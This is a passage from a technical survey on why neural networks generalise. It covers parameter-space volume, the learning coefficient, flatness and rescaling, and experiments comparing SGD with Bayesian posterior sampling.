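Parity is clearly simpler than a random table by Lempel-Ziv, but as complex as a function can be by sensitivity. Its program is short, but a formula made only of AND, OR and NOT needs about 50 connectives. Its volume fits the sensitivity measure better, since De Palma and colleagues' work implies that this volume is exponentially small. The rows for x1 and x4 show a smaller flaw in the Lempel-Ziv score. If the weights for all seven inputs come from the same distribution, these two functions must have exactly the same volume. Their Lempel-Ziv scores still differ because of the order in which the table lists the inputs, so small differences in the score mean little.

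In 2023, Mingard and colleagues knew of no such comparison of measures for standard image collections. Researchers have since proposed measures that work for large networks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, blend one input gradually into another and record how the network's output changes along the way. They fit a polynomial to this curve as a sum of standard terms T_k of increasing degree k, with coefficients c_k, and compute an "effective degree":

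$$\text{ED} = \sum_{k} |c_k|\, k$$

They then average over many pairs of inputs. The effective degree is low when the output changes steadily and high when it swings back and forth. The measure depends only on the function the network computes, so rescaling the weights without changing that function doesn't affect it.

Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of training settings and three random seeds for each. Effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. Measures of sharpness, or how steeply the error rises around the trained weights, did worse. The norm of the weights correlated in the wrong direction, with larger norms going with smaller gaps. In one set of larger models fine-tuned on ImageNet, sharpness also correlated in the wrong direction, while effective degree did not. The team reported the best-performing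 variant of each measure, which somewhat inflates all the correlations.

These results support the idea that simple functions generalise well in realistic networks, with simplicity defined independently of the weights. They do not show that functions with a low effective degree have large volumes, because nobody measured the volumes. Polynomial degree also misjudges the simplicity of some functions. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it works very badly for functions such as rounding a number down to the nearest multiple of ten, which is easy to describe but has a graph full of jumps.

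### Real tasks must be simple in the same sense

A network's bias helps only if it suits the task, as the no-free-lunch theorem makes precise. Suppose a function assigns one of k values to each of n inputs, and we know its values on m of them. Then k^(n−m) functions fit what we know. At any unseen input, each of the k values occurs in exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions, so the known values give no reason to prefer one over another. With yes-or-no outputs, exactly half of the fitting functions output 1 at any unseen input, so averaged over all possible targets, every learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong. Mingard and colleagues note that this includes their strongly biased networks, their weakly biased ones and a learner with no bias.

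A bias towards simplicity can still be very useful. Only about 2^33 of the 2^128 functions have complexities up to 32 bits. A learner that does well on all of these has to do worse than chance elsewhere, but it can spread the loss over so many complex functions that the loss on each is negligible. Whether the bias helps overall depends on which tasks come up.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with whole numbers from 0 to 18. Suppose f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), reduced to its remainder after division by 19, fits equally well and gives f(0) = 9. Counting parameters doesn't favor either rule, because each belongs to a family of just 361 functions. The second family may look contrived, but only because we already prefer straight lines.

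The past success of simple rules does not by itself justify expecting them to work on the next task. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies to whole tasks, so a record of earlier tasks places no logical limit on the next one. Evolution also needs an initial bias to do better than chance on new questions. Suppose each creature in an infinite population is hard-wired with one function, and only those that answer each day's question correctly survive. If the population starts with every function from 0–18 to 0–18 in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will get a new question right, however many different questions came before.

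The volume argument therefore depends on facts about the world as well as about networks. Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that pictures of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each, vary in about 15 effective dimensions, and that CIFAR-10 pictures, which consist of 3,072 numbers each, vary in about 35. This shows that the pictures are highly structured, but not that their labels are a simple function of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues give more direct evidence, estimating that a random network is far more likely to produce the true image labels than random labels. This comparison needs no measure of complexity, because it tests how well the prior matches the task. Simplicity becomes relevant when we ask why similar architectures suit so many different tasks.

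A task can be simple by one standard and still not suit the network. Programs that find the remainder after division by 10, 7 or 4 differ only in the number they divide by, yet Teney and colleagues' ReLU networks generalised only for 10.

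## How is the volume around a trained network measured?

Counting how often random weights produce each function works for tables of 128 entries but is hopeless for even a very small language model. Pythia 31M has about 31 million weights, and by one estimate, the chance that random weights behave like the trained model is about one in 10^360,000,000. A computer that had tried a billion weight settings every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27.

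The alternative is to start from a trained network and measure its local volume, the size of the surrounding region of parameter space in which its behaviour stays nearly the same.

### From distances to a volume

The Pythia estimate comes from Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They adapted the method that Huang and colleagues had used on the house-number networks:

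1. Take the trained weights as the anchor.
2. Set a limit on behavioural change. Scherlis and Belrose give the same inputs to the anchor and to an altered network, and compare the output probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Their usual limit is an average of 0.01 nats. On a yes-or-no question, a shift from 50% to 57% is about that large.
3. Choose a random direction in parameter space, which changes all the weights at once in fixed proportions.
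4. Find the distance r at which the change in behaviour reaches the limit, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for many directions, usually between 100 and 3,000, and convert the distances to a volume.

The conversion works like measuring the area of an island from a flagpole in the middle. A thin slice of the island that reaches a distance r from the pole has an area proportional to r². With n weights instead of two dimensions, the exponent is n:

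$$\text{volume} = B_n \times \text{average of } r^n$$

Here B_n is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. The formula covers every point reachable from the anchor in a straight line without leaving the region.

This plain volume can be infinite. In one collection of handwritten digits, some pixels are blank in every test picture, so the weights for those pixels can take any value without changing the network's behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by the bell curve used to draw the starting weights. The result is the probability that a random draw lands in the region around the anchor. By the bits-back argument, the negative logarithm of this probability is the number of bits that the behaviour fixes in the weights.

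Huang and colleagues had limited the error on the training set. Limiting the KL divergence from the anchor instead requires no correct answers, and it is stricter because two networks can have equally low error and still behave differently.

### Why a few long directions decide the total

In a network with a million weights, a direction 0.1% longer than another counts 10^434 times as much, because the formula raises the distance to the millionth power. The largest term therefore contributes almost all of the average, and random sampling nearly always misses the longest directions.

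Suppose the region is an ellipsoid, with half of its semi-axes of length 1 and half of length 10. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 3.16, the geometric mean of those lengths. But a random direction has components along all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the boundary, so in high dimensions almost every measured distance is about 1.41. For a network with 4,810 weights, the smallest that Scherlis and Belrose tested, estimating the volume from these distances would give a result about 1,700 orders of magnitude too small.

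Importance sampling reduces the problem by choosing promising directions more often and correcting for the uneven choice. Adam, a variant of SGD, keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight. A low average suggests that the weight has little effect, so the region probably extends a long way in that direction. Scherlis and Belrose used these averages to favour such weights and got much higher estimates than they did from purely random directions. On the smallest network, the diagonal of the curvature matrix worked about as well as Adam's averages. They were surprised that the full matrix hardly helped.

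The estimates tend to rise as more directions are sampled, because new samples can include a long direction that earlier ones missed. The chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, which is negligible when the estimates run to thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. Researchers can therefore treat each estimate as a lower bound and prefer the sampling method that gives the largest value. How far the estimates lie below the true volumes remains unknown.

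### What the estimates show

The probability for Pythia 31M corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. Listing the weights at 16 bits each would take less than half as many. A lower bound on volume gives an upper bound on bits, so part of the excess may be estimation error. Trained weights may also be improbable under the distribution of starting weights, so a code based on that distribution would need many bits to describe them. Either way, the figure is a poor measure of how much the model has learned, and comparisons between networks are more informative.

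During Pythia's training, the local volume dropped rapidly at first and then declined smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose had expected this, because a network that has learned more should take more bits to describe. A larger volume therefore doesn't indicate a better network when the networks differ in how well they fit the data. Scherlis and Belrose's prediction about generalisation applies only to networks that have all reached low training error.

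They tested it on an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one copy normally and "poisoned" the other with Huang and colleagues' extra objective, which rewards wrong answers on a separate set of images. For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger local volume, apparently because the extra objective slowed its learning. After about 30,000 steps, its volume fell below the normal network's, around the time the two networks' errors on new images diverged sharply. The difference also appeared when the team measured behaviour only on the clean training images, where the two networks' answers are indistinguishable.

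This agrees with the volume argument, but comparing two lower bounds cannot prove which region is larger. In the normal network, a single unusually long direction raised the random-sampling estimate almost to the level of the importance-sampled estimates.

### A local volume is only part of a function's volume

A local volume covers only one neighbourhood of the weight settings that compute a function. It leaves out any part of the same region that a straight line from the anchor can't reach without leaving the region. It also leaves out separate regions, such as those produced by reordering the units of a layer.

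Reordering multiplies the volume of most functions by about the same factor, so it hardly affects comparisons. A more serious problem is that one function may have many distinct implementations and another only a few. The first can then have the larger total volume even if the region around each of its implementations is smaller.

The limit on behaviour also differs from the usual definition of a function, which depends only on the final labels. A network that gives the same labels as the anchor but with much greater confidence computes the same function by that definition, yet it lies outside the KL region. The region can also include networks that label a few borderline inputs differently from the anchor.

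### The learning coefficient

A second way to describe the region is to measure how fast it shrinks as the allowed error gets smaller. This approach comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and we accept any setting whose loss (the error measure that training reduces) is at most 0.0001. If the loss is x² + y², the acceptable settings form a quarter of a disc of radius 0.01, with an area of about 0.000079. If the loss is x²y², the product xy only has to be at most 0.01, so one weight can be large as long as the other is small. The acceptable area is then about 0.056, some 700 times larger.

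| Loss | Area with error below 0.0001 | Area with error below 0.000001 | Learning coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 0.000079 | 0.00000079 | 1 |
| x² | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1/2 |
| x²y² | 0.056 | 0.0079 | 1/2 |
| x²y⁴ | 0.19 | 0.062 | 1/4 |

At the stricter limit, x²y² has about 10,000 times the area of x² + y². The general law for the volume V(ε) with error below a small ε is

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

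The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Apart from the logarithmic term, halving a small allowed error requires λ more bits of precision. The multiplicity m is a whole number, equal to 2 for x²y² and 1 for the other three losses, and c is a constant. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) apply the law to the neighbourhood of a single minimum, such as the weights that training finds.

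If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2, and a weight that has no effect contributes nothing. So λ is a rough measure of how many directions the data constrain.

The coefficient λ alone doesn't determine the volume, which also depends on the constant c. The loss 10,000(x² + y²) has the same λ as x² + y², but its acceptable area is 10,000 times smaller. For networks with millions of weights, differences in c could change the volume enormously at any error that matters in practice.

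The coefficient also determines how the preferred region changes with the amount of data. Under the posterior for n examples, the cost of a region with loss L and coefficient λ is approximately

$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

and the posterior concentrates on regions with low cost. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 50, and another has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 100. With 1,000 examples, the costs are about 455 and 791, so the first region wins despite its worse fit. With 100,000 examples, they are about 11,576 and 11,151, and the second region wins. This is a result about ideal Bayesian learning, which SGD need not follow.

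### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a realistic network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by disturbing the trained weights w* and recording how much the loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\left(\text{average loss of the disturbed networks} - \text{loss at } w^*\right)$$

The disturbed weights come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added random noise. An extra term pulls the weights back towards w*. The noise pushes the loss up and the gradient brings it down, so the time the weights spend at each level of loss is in a known proportion to the volume at that level. If the volume grows as ε^λ, the average rise in loss is λ ln n/n, which gives the formula. With 50,000 examples and an average rise of 0.1, the estimate of λ is about 460.

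The estimates were accurate for linear networks, whose units output their weighted sums unchanged, with up to 100 million weights. Theorists had already worked out the true coefficients for these networks. In an ordinary image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries each step's movement into the next) all led to lower estimates and better test accuracy. The true coefficients of that network are unknown, so its estimates can only be compared with one another.

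*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the coefficient exactly, but only for models with two parameters. It also warns that SGLD has no theoretical guarantee of convergence and that tuning it can take considerable effort when the right answer is unknown. A review of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), notes that changes in the estimates coincide with recognisable stages in a transformer's training. However, researchers have matched the two only in hindsight and have not yet predicted a stage.

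### Does a low coefficient mean a compressible network?

If a trained network sits in a large region, one should be able to round its weights coarsely without leaving it. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn this into a prediction. They compare the volume of the region with the volume of one cell of a rounding grid, and obtain the number of bits needed for each of a network's d weights:

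$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

In a bowl-shaped region, λ/d is 1/2, so each extra bit per weight makes the error four times smaller. If λ/d is 1/20, one extra bit makes it about a million times smaller. The derivation is informal because a cell with a small enough volume can still stick out of an oddly shaped region. The same paper proves a theorem about a code for the data, in which the leading term of the extra length is λ log n.

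Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and looked for the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Models with higher estimated coefficients needed finer rounding. The relation was close to linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98), although the fit left out some checkpoints. The team sees this as independent support for the estimates, but cautions that these depend on the sampling settings and probably differ from the true coefficients.

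*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives more reason for that caution. It examined Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the neighbourhood of the trained network. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only that pull and not the loss.

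Ji and colleagues instead measured curvature inside the region where predictions stay the same. The number of constrained directions did not settle at a fixed value, but rose about sixteenfold when they made the test 100 times more sensitive. The coefficient λ is defined in the limit of vanishingly small errors, which their measurements had not reached. An estimate of λ can still rise and fall with compressibility across the checkpoints of one model, as Urdshals and colleagues found, without being close to the theoretical value.

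Scherlis and Belrose found no sign of a low coefficient in their measurements. As they relaxed the limit on behavioural change, the local volume of Pythia 31M grew roughly as the limit to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights, as if every weight mattered. They suggest that the KL measure or the bell curve over weights is responsible. Their sampling alone could also produce this exponent. Almost any random direction changes some important weight, so the distance to the limit in that direction grows with the limit's square root, even if most weights don't affect behaviour.

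### The same function in a sharper place

Rescaling is a problem for any method that judges a network by the region around its weights. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number and dividing the next layer by the same number leaves the function unchanged, a fact that Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017).

A ReLU unit with incoming weight w1 and outgoing weight w2 computes the same function at (w1, w2) = (1, 1) as at (100, 0.01). The loss (w1w2 − 1)² is zero at both settings, but its curvature in the steepest direction is 2(w1² + w2²), which is 4 at the first and about 20,000 at the second. Generalisation depends only on the function, so the curvature can't explain it.

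The objection defeats three ways of measuring flatness:

- **Curvature.** Every minimum with non-zero curvature has an equivalent one that is as sharp as one likes.
- **The worst loss within a fixed distance.** One can shrink a layer until setting all its weights to zero falls within that distance, and the network then gives a constant output.
- **The plain volume of the connected low-error region.** It is infinite for every minimum whose layers are not all zeros, so it cannot rank them.

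In the small example, the settings with w1w2 between 0.9 and 1.1 form a band that never ends. The part with w1 between 1 and 10 has an area of 0.46, the part between 10 and 100 has another 0.46, and so on.

Rescaling also stretches the region reachable in a straight line from the anchor, so measuring only that region does not solve the problem. If one layer has 1,000 more weights than the next, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the next layer's multiplies the plain local volume by 2^1000, provided the volume is finite.

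*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes multiplying a layer's curvature by the squared norm of its weights. In the example, the curvature in the direction of w1 is 2w2², and multiplying it by w1² gives 2 at both settings. This corrects for rescaling whole layers, but *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that rescaling individual units can still change such measures.

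In theory, the objection does not apply to the learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues proved that the coefficient stays the same under any smooth and reversible change of variables, and in the example λ is 1/2 at both settings. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, report that their estimates are also invariant to rescaling. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) defines the coefficient with a probability density over the weights. A smooth density that is positive at the minimum can change the constant c but not the exponent.

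### What a fixed distribution repairs

The volume argument uses a function's total share of parameter space under a stated distribution. That share is finite because successive stretches of the endless band have less and less probability. It also doesn't depend on which setting we examine, since (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) belong to the same function and count towards the same total. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling therefore does not affect P(f).

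Rescaling the weights affects the local volume even with a probability distribution over them. If both weights come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the probability density at (100, 0.01) is about 10^2,171 times lower than at (1, 1). The region around (100, 0.01) has far less local volume, although the function is identical. Some of the difference in local volume between two trained networks may therefore come from the size of their weights rather than the functions they compute.

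Fixing a distribution also leaves open why we should choose that one. Dinh and colleagues note that the same family of functions can be described with different parameters, which lets us reshape the regions at will. Suppose a weight w is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that it is below 0.25 a quarter of the time. If we write w as v² and spread v evenly instead, w is below 0.25 half of the time. Volumes would stay the same if we converted the original distribution along with the weights, but the mathematics doesn't determine whether w or v should be evenly spread in the first place. The distribution of starting weights is a reasonable choice because training uses it, but claims about volume then depend on how the network is initialised as well as on its architecture.

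### Better networks in smaller regions

The networks that generalise best do not always have the largest regions. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of data, then compared the sizes of their regions on the same small dataset.

They trained one network on 60 handwritten digits and another on all 60,000, including those 60. Both fit the 60 digits, so both are possible results of training on them. The network trained on only 60 digits reached a test accuracy of about 67.5%, and the other reached 97.7%. They then measured the region around each network in which the loss on the 60 digits stayed below 0.1. The region was much larger around the network with the lower test accuracy.

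The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, at every training-set size tested, the trained network had a larger region than networks trained on more data. As the data grew, the regions around newly trained networks shrank at a steady rate. For a simple network trained on the digits, a thousandfold increase in data cut the longest measured distance to about 28% of its original length, and the volume depends on that distance raised to the power of the number of weights.

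Fan and colleagues averaged over 500 random directions without importance sampling, and they used plain volume instead of probability under a bell curve. To limit the rescaling problem, they scaled each direction by the size of the weights in each layer. Long directions dominate these estimates too, but the result for the digits doesn't depend on rare directions, since the average and shortest distances were also greater around the network trained on 60 digits.

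These results refute the general claim that a flatter minimum generalises better, and they rule out using local volume to compare networks trained on different amounts of data. They are consistent with the claim that training favours large volumes. That claim explains why training on 60 digits never produces the better network, which occupies too little of the space of networks that fit those digits.

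The unit with 27 weight settings behaves the same way. If the true rule is AND and the training data cover only (0,0) and (1,0), guess and check usually returns "always 0", which has twelve times the volume of AND but gets (1,1) wrong. Training on all four inputs leaves only AND. More data helps by ruling out incorrect functions with larger volumes, without changing any function's volume.

A defender of the volume argument can accept all this and still claim that large-volume functions generalise better than most other functions that fit the same data, though not necessarily better than the best one. Other results from the same study support this weaker claim. Adding mislabelled examples to the training set almost always led to smaller regions and worse generalisation. Even small amounts of mislabelled data shrank the regions more than the same amount of correctly labelled data did. With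 the training set held fixed, training with small batches led to larger regions and better test accuracy, as did sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for flat regions.

Two tasks, separating the arms of a spiral and arithmetic with remainders after division by 97, fit less well. With enough data, training on these tasks sometimes found networks with smaller regions than networks trained on more data had, so it had not found the largest region available. In the arithmetic task, a network trained on a third of all possible sums fitted them quickly but generalised only much later, a delay known as grokking. Its region shrank steadily throughout, even while test accuracy was flat.

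Fan and colleagues reply that many small regions can have a larger total volume than a few big ones. They add that the differences in these tasks were no larger than those between repeated runs. The point about total volume is legitimate, because the volume argument was always about totals. But it means that no measurement around a single network can refute the argument, since a defender can always suppose there are more regions elsewhere. Really testing it requires estimating the volume of all the networks that fit the data, as Pakman and colleagues did for networks with binary weights.

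## Does gradient descent pick functions in proportion to their volume?

The volumes tell us what guess and check would return. Nobody trains large networks that way, so the volume argument needs an extra assumption about SGD:

$$P_{\text{SGD}}(f \mid S) \approx P(f \mid S)$$

The right-hand side is the posterior, which is f's share of the total volume that fits the training data S. The left-hand side is the probability that training ends at f, given random starting weights and random batches. This probability depends on when training stops, usually at the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data) with no training errors. Runs that never reach that point don't count. Here ≈ means agreement on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of three matters little because the probabilities range over dozens of orders of magnitude.

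### Starting points and end points

The posterior counts the weight settings that already compute f and fit the data. P_SGD counts the starting points from which training leads to f, and most of those don't fit the data.

A function's posterior probability can differ a lot from the probability that gradient descent finds it. Suppose a network has one weight, drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. Settings from 0 to 10 compute f, settings from 98 to 100 compute g, and all others make training errors. The posterior probability of f is then 10/12, or 83%. But if the loss peaks at 30 and slopes down on both sides, gradient descent reaches g from every starting point above 30, which is 70% of them. The definition of SGD doesn't rule out such a loss landscape.

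In other cases gradient descent and guess and check agree exactly. Suppose the output is w1 + w2, the only training example requires an output of 1, and both starting weights come from a bell curve around zero. The gradient of the squared error always changes w1 and w2 by equal amounts, so their difference keeps its starting value. Training therefore ends at a random point on the line w1 + w2 = 1, determined by that difference. Guess and check would give the same distribution if it accepted only points on that line, because the sum and the difference of two such weights are independent. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof by Matthews and colleagues that gradient descent samples the posterior exactly in linear regression.

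For ordinary networks, which are not linear in their weights, the argument is informal. In the example with one weight, f had only five times the volume of g, so the slopes could easily make gradient descent find g more often. If f had 10^50 times the volume, the slopes would have to offset a factor of about that size, which seems unlikely. Mingard and colleagues compare this to the evolution of RNA, which tends to find the folded shapes that the most sequences produce because it reaches them first. They are more cautious about an analogy with physics. Gradient descent with evenly distributed noise converges to a posterior if it runs long enough, but the noise in SGD is uneven and training usually stops early.

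This reasoning implies that SGD should follow the posterior closely when volumes differ enormously and less closely when they don't.

### Training the same network a million times

Mingard and colleagues tested the assumption by training networks from new random weights, usually between 10,000 and a million times, and counting how often each function appeared. They identified each function by the labels it assigned to a small test set.

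| Task | Network | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, odd or even | Fully connected, two hidden layers of 1,024 units | 10,000 | 100 |
| Pictures of clothing, two groups | The same, and convolutional networks | 10,000 | 100 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | LSTM, a type of recurrent network | 45,000 | 50 |
| Radar signals from the upper atmosphere | Fully connected, three hidden layers of 256 units | 301 | 50 |

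Guess and check was impractical with 10,000 training examples, so they estimated the posterior from the Gaussian process for an infinitely wide version of the network. When some outputs of a Gaussian process are fixed, the rest follow a Gaussian distribution given by a standard formula. They fixed the training images' outputs close to their correct values, drew outputs for the 100 test images, and converted those to labels. They repeated the draw a million times to estimate each function's posterior probability.

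There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label 100 test images. On the digits, the same few dozen labellings accounted for 90% of the SGD runs and 90% of the posterior. For most of these labellings, the probability under SGD was within a factor of ten of the posterior probability. The two methods had 913 labellings in common, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Only about one labelling in 10^25 has three or fewer errors on the 100 images, so a learner with no bias would practically never find one.

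The correlations on the other tasks were weaker but still clear. Changing the architecture also affected both distributions similarly. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, made the lowest-error function more likely both in the posterior and in training.

One result casts doubt on the idea that gradient descent samples functions by volume simply because it is gradient descent. The neural tangent kernel describes gradient descent in the limit of infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. On the digits, the functions found in this limit accounted for only 77.5% of the posterior and 65.8% of the SGD runs. Real SGD was closer to the posterior than this idealised version was. Mingard and colleagues suspect the tiny steps are responsible, but they did not settle the question.

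### What 100 test images can show

The test sets are so small because estimating a function's probability requires seeing it come up repeatedly. Doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed, so going from 100 images to 200 would increase the number from a million to a trillion.

The agreement on 913 functions is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it amounts to far fewer than 913 separate tests. Mingard and colleagues found that a few hard images caused most of the errors, and that the networks got different images wrong almost independently of one another. A function's probability is therefore roughly the product of the probabilities for the individual images. If SGD and the posterior give similar error probabilities for the hard images, they will also give similar probabilities for hundreds of combinations of those errors.

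Independence also makes it risky to extrapolate to more images. Suppose the probabilities of a typical function differ by a factor of two on 100 images, and each further 100 images doubles that factor. On 10,000 images they would differ by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Their logarithms could still be fairly close, but SGD would hardly be drawing individual functions in proportion to their volume.

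The experiment also covers only likely functions. The team plotted a function's probability only if the function came up at least ten times, which for a million runs means a probability of at least one in 100,000. Their estimated posterior probabilities fell by many more orders of magnitude as test errors increased. They say they can only conjecture that SGD avoids the worst functions to the same degree.

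The posterior was approximate because it belonged to an infinitely wide network, not the one the team trained. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the Gaussian process posterior also has no exact formula. The team used a further approximation that tends to underestimate probabilities, and corrected for this by multiplying all the estimates for a task by a constant (3.59 for the digits, 97 for the radar signals and 115,000 for the film reviews). This correction doesn't change the ranking of functions, but it makes the film-review result weak evidence about absolute probabilities. In a smaller test on film reviews that avoided this approximation, the functions found by both methods made up 77% of the trained networks and 54% of the posterior. That test used only 2,200 training runs, so some of the missing overlap may be due to chance.

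### Where training departs from the posterior

The agreement gets worse with less data. The table compares the posterior for the digits with networks trained by Adagrad, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight.

| Training examples | Test error after training | Test error of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.68% | 5.29% |
| 5,000 | 1.24% | 1.98% |
| 10,000 | 1.14% | 1.61% |

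With 1,000 examples, only about 40% of the trained networks computed a function that also came up in posterior sampling, and the trained networks had about half the error of the sampled ones. A network drawn by volume would have generalised well, but something in the training process improved generalisation further.

Wrong labels had the opposite effect. When the team randomised 20% of the training labels, the test error was 5.8% for the posterior and 13.4% for the trained networks. Training found nearly all the functions that were likely under the posterior, but these made up only 24.3% of its results, and the rest had low posterior probability. Random labels make volumes less uneven among the functions that fit, so under the informal argument we should expect a weaker match here.

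The details of training matter too. These results are for the same network, the same digits and cross-entropy loss:

| Training method | Batch size | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times higher | 512 | 2.14% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

The methods are all variants of SGD, and the posterior is the same in every row, so volume can't explain why one row is better than another. Smaller batches aren't always better either. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, larger batches gave lower test error. Training with Adam for another 64 epochs after it had fitted the data lowered test error from 2.20% to 1.73% and brought the distribution of functions it found closer to the posterior.

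Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects. An unbiased learner would have an error of 50%, and every method in the table has an error of 3% or less. The team attributes most of that drop to the posterior and the remaining point or two to the choice of method. That is a fair description of this task, but 100 images of digits leave little room for second-order effects, and a similar difference between methods could matter much more on a harder task. The team also suggests that the optimiser may have a larger influence where errors are larger.

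### Predicting what networks learn on seven inputs

Functions of seven binary inputs avoid the problem of small test sets, because the full table has only 128 entries. In their 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues used the measured prior to predict how complex the functions learned by trained networks would be. If a function gives wrong answers on a fraction ε of all inputs, it survives m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has one chance in 29 of fitting 32 examples, and one in about 850 of fitting 64. The prediction for functions of complexity K is then

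$$P(K \mid S) \propto P(K)\,\big\langle (1-\varepsilon)^m \big\rangle$$

P(K) is the share of parameter space that computes functions of complexity K. The angle brackets denote an average over the five functions of complexity K with the fewest errors, since these are the most likely to survive. The formula does not involve training.

The team compared the predictions with 1,000 trained networks for each of several target functions and training-set sizes. They used tanh networks with a strong bias towards simple functions (weight spread 1) and with a weaker one (weight spread 8). The predictions reproduced the main trends in both. This is stronger evidence than a match for one kind of network, because changing the spread changes only the prior in the formula and the trained networks differed in the way that change predicted. Averaging over one function or 50 instead of five made little difference.

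The test is still coarse. It groups all functions of the same complexity together, so SGD could strongly prefer some of them to others without affecting the result. The preprint describes the averaging step as rather crude. Mingard and colleagues also made a more direct comparison, using a network with 16,384 units per layer as a stand-in for the Gaussian process. They trained only its last layer, using Adam. The network is linear in that layer's weights, so training it samples the posterior for the same reason as in the w1 + w2 example. The results closely matched those of ordinary networks with every layer trained.

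Networks of ordinary width change their internal representation of their inputs during training, which researchers call feature learning. Infinitely wide networks don't, so the Gaussian process leaves it out. Mingard and colleagues think feature learning probably helps to explain why neural networks outperform other methods on large datasets. They also suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser introduces. They claim that the prior explains why large networks generalise at all, but allow that SGD may explain why some generalise better than others.

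### Simple patterns come first

The posterior doesn't describe the order in which a network learns patterns during training. Mingard and colleagues mention several studies that use different measures of complexity and agree that SGD learns simple patterns before complex ones. Paren cites work by Nakkiran and colleagues, who found in 2019 that networks first learn a roughly linear rule and keep it as they learn more.

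*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested this with artificial images that share only simple statistics with real ones, such as the average brightness of each pixel and the correlations between pairs of pixels. Networks classified these images well early in training but later lost the ability, because they had come to depend on more complex patterns that the artificial images lacked. The paper also reports evidence that language models learn the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences before longer patterns.

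A volume account predicts much the same order of learning, so this is not proof that the path of training produces the preference for simplicity. Suppose that at each stage the network computes whichever function has the largest volume among those with the current level of error. While the error is high, a very simple function is good enough. As the error falls, simple functions no longer fit well enough, and the network computes more complex ones with smaller volumes. The order of learning can separate the two accounts only if training skips a large-volume function that fits equally well, and these studies did not measure volumes.

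The order matters in practice because it makes the result depend on when training stops. If training stops early, the network may rely on simple statistics that it would have stopped using after a longer run.

### Parity: easy to describe, hard to find

Parity is a better test because gradient methods have particular trouble with it. Paren used a version in which the output depends on only half of the input bits, and the learner isn't told which half. With 16 bits, there are 12,870 possible choices for that half. Each example rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so a program that tried them all would usually need only about 20 examples.

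Gradient descent can't easily narrow down the candidates in this way. Flipping any one of the relevant bits reverses the answer, so no single bit is correlated with it, and neither is any group of bits that leaves out a relevant one. A network that has found seven of the eight bits does no better than chance, and the slope of the loss changes little to reflect its progress. Paren cites a 1998 result by Kearns showing that any method that learns only from statistical averages over the data needs exponentially many of them to learn the hardest parities.

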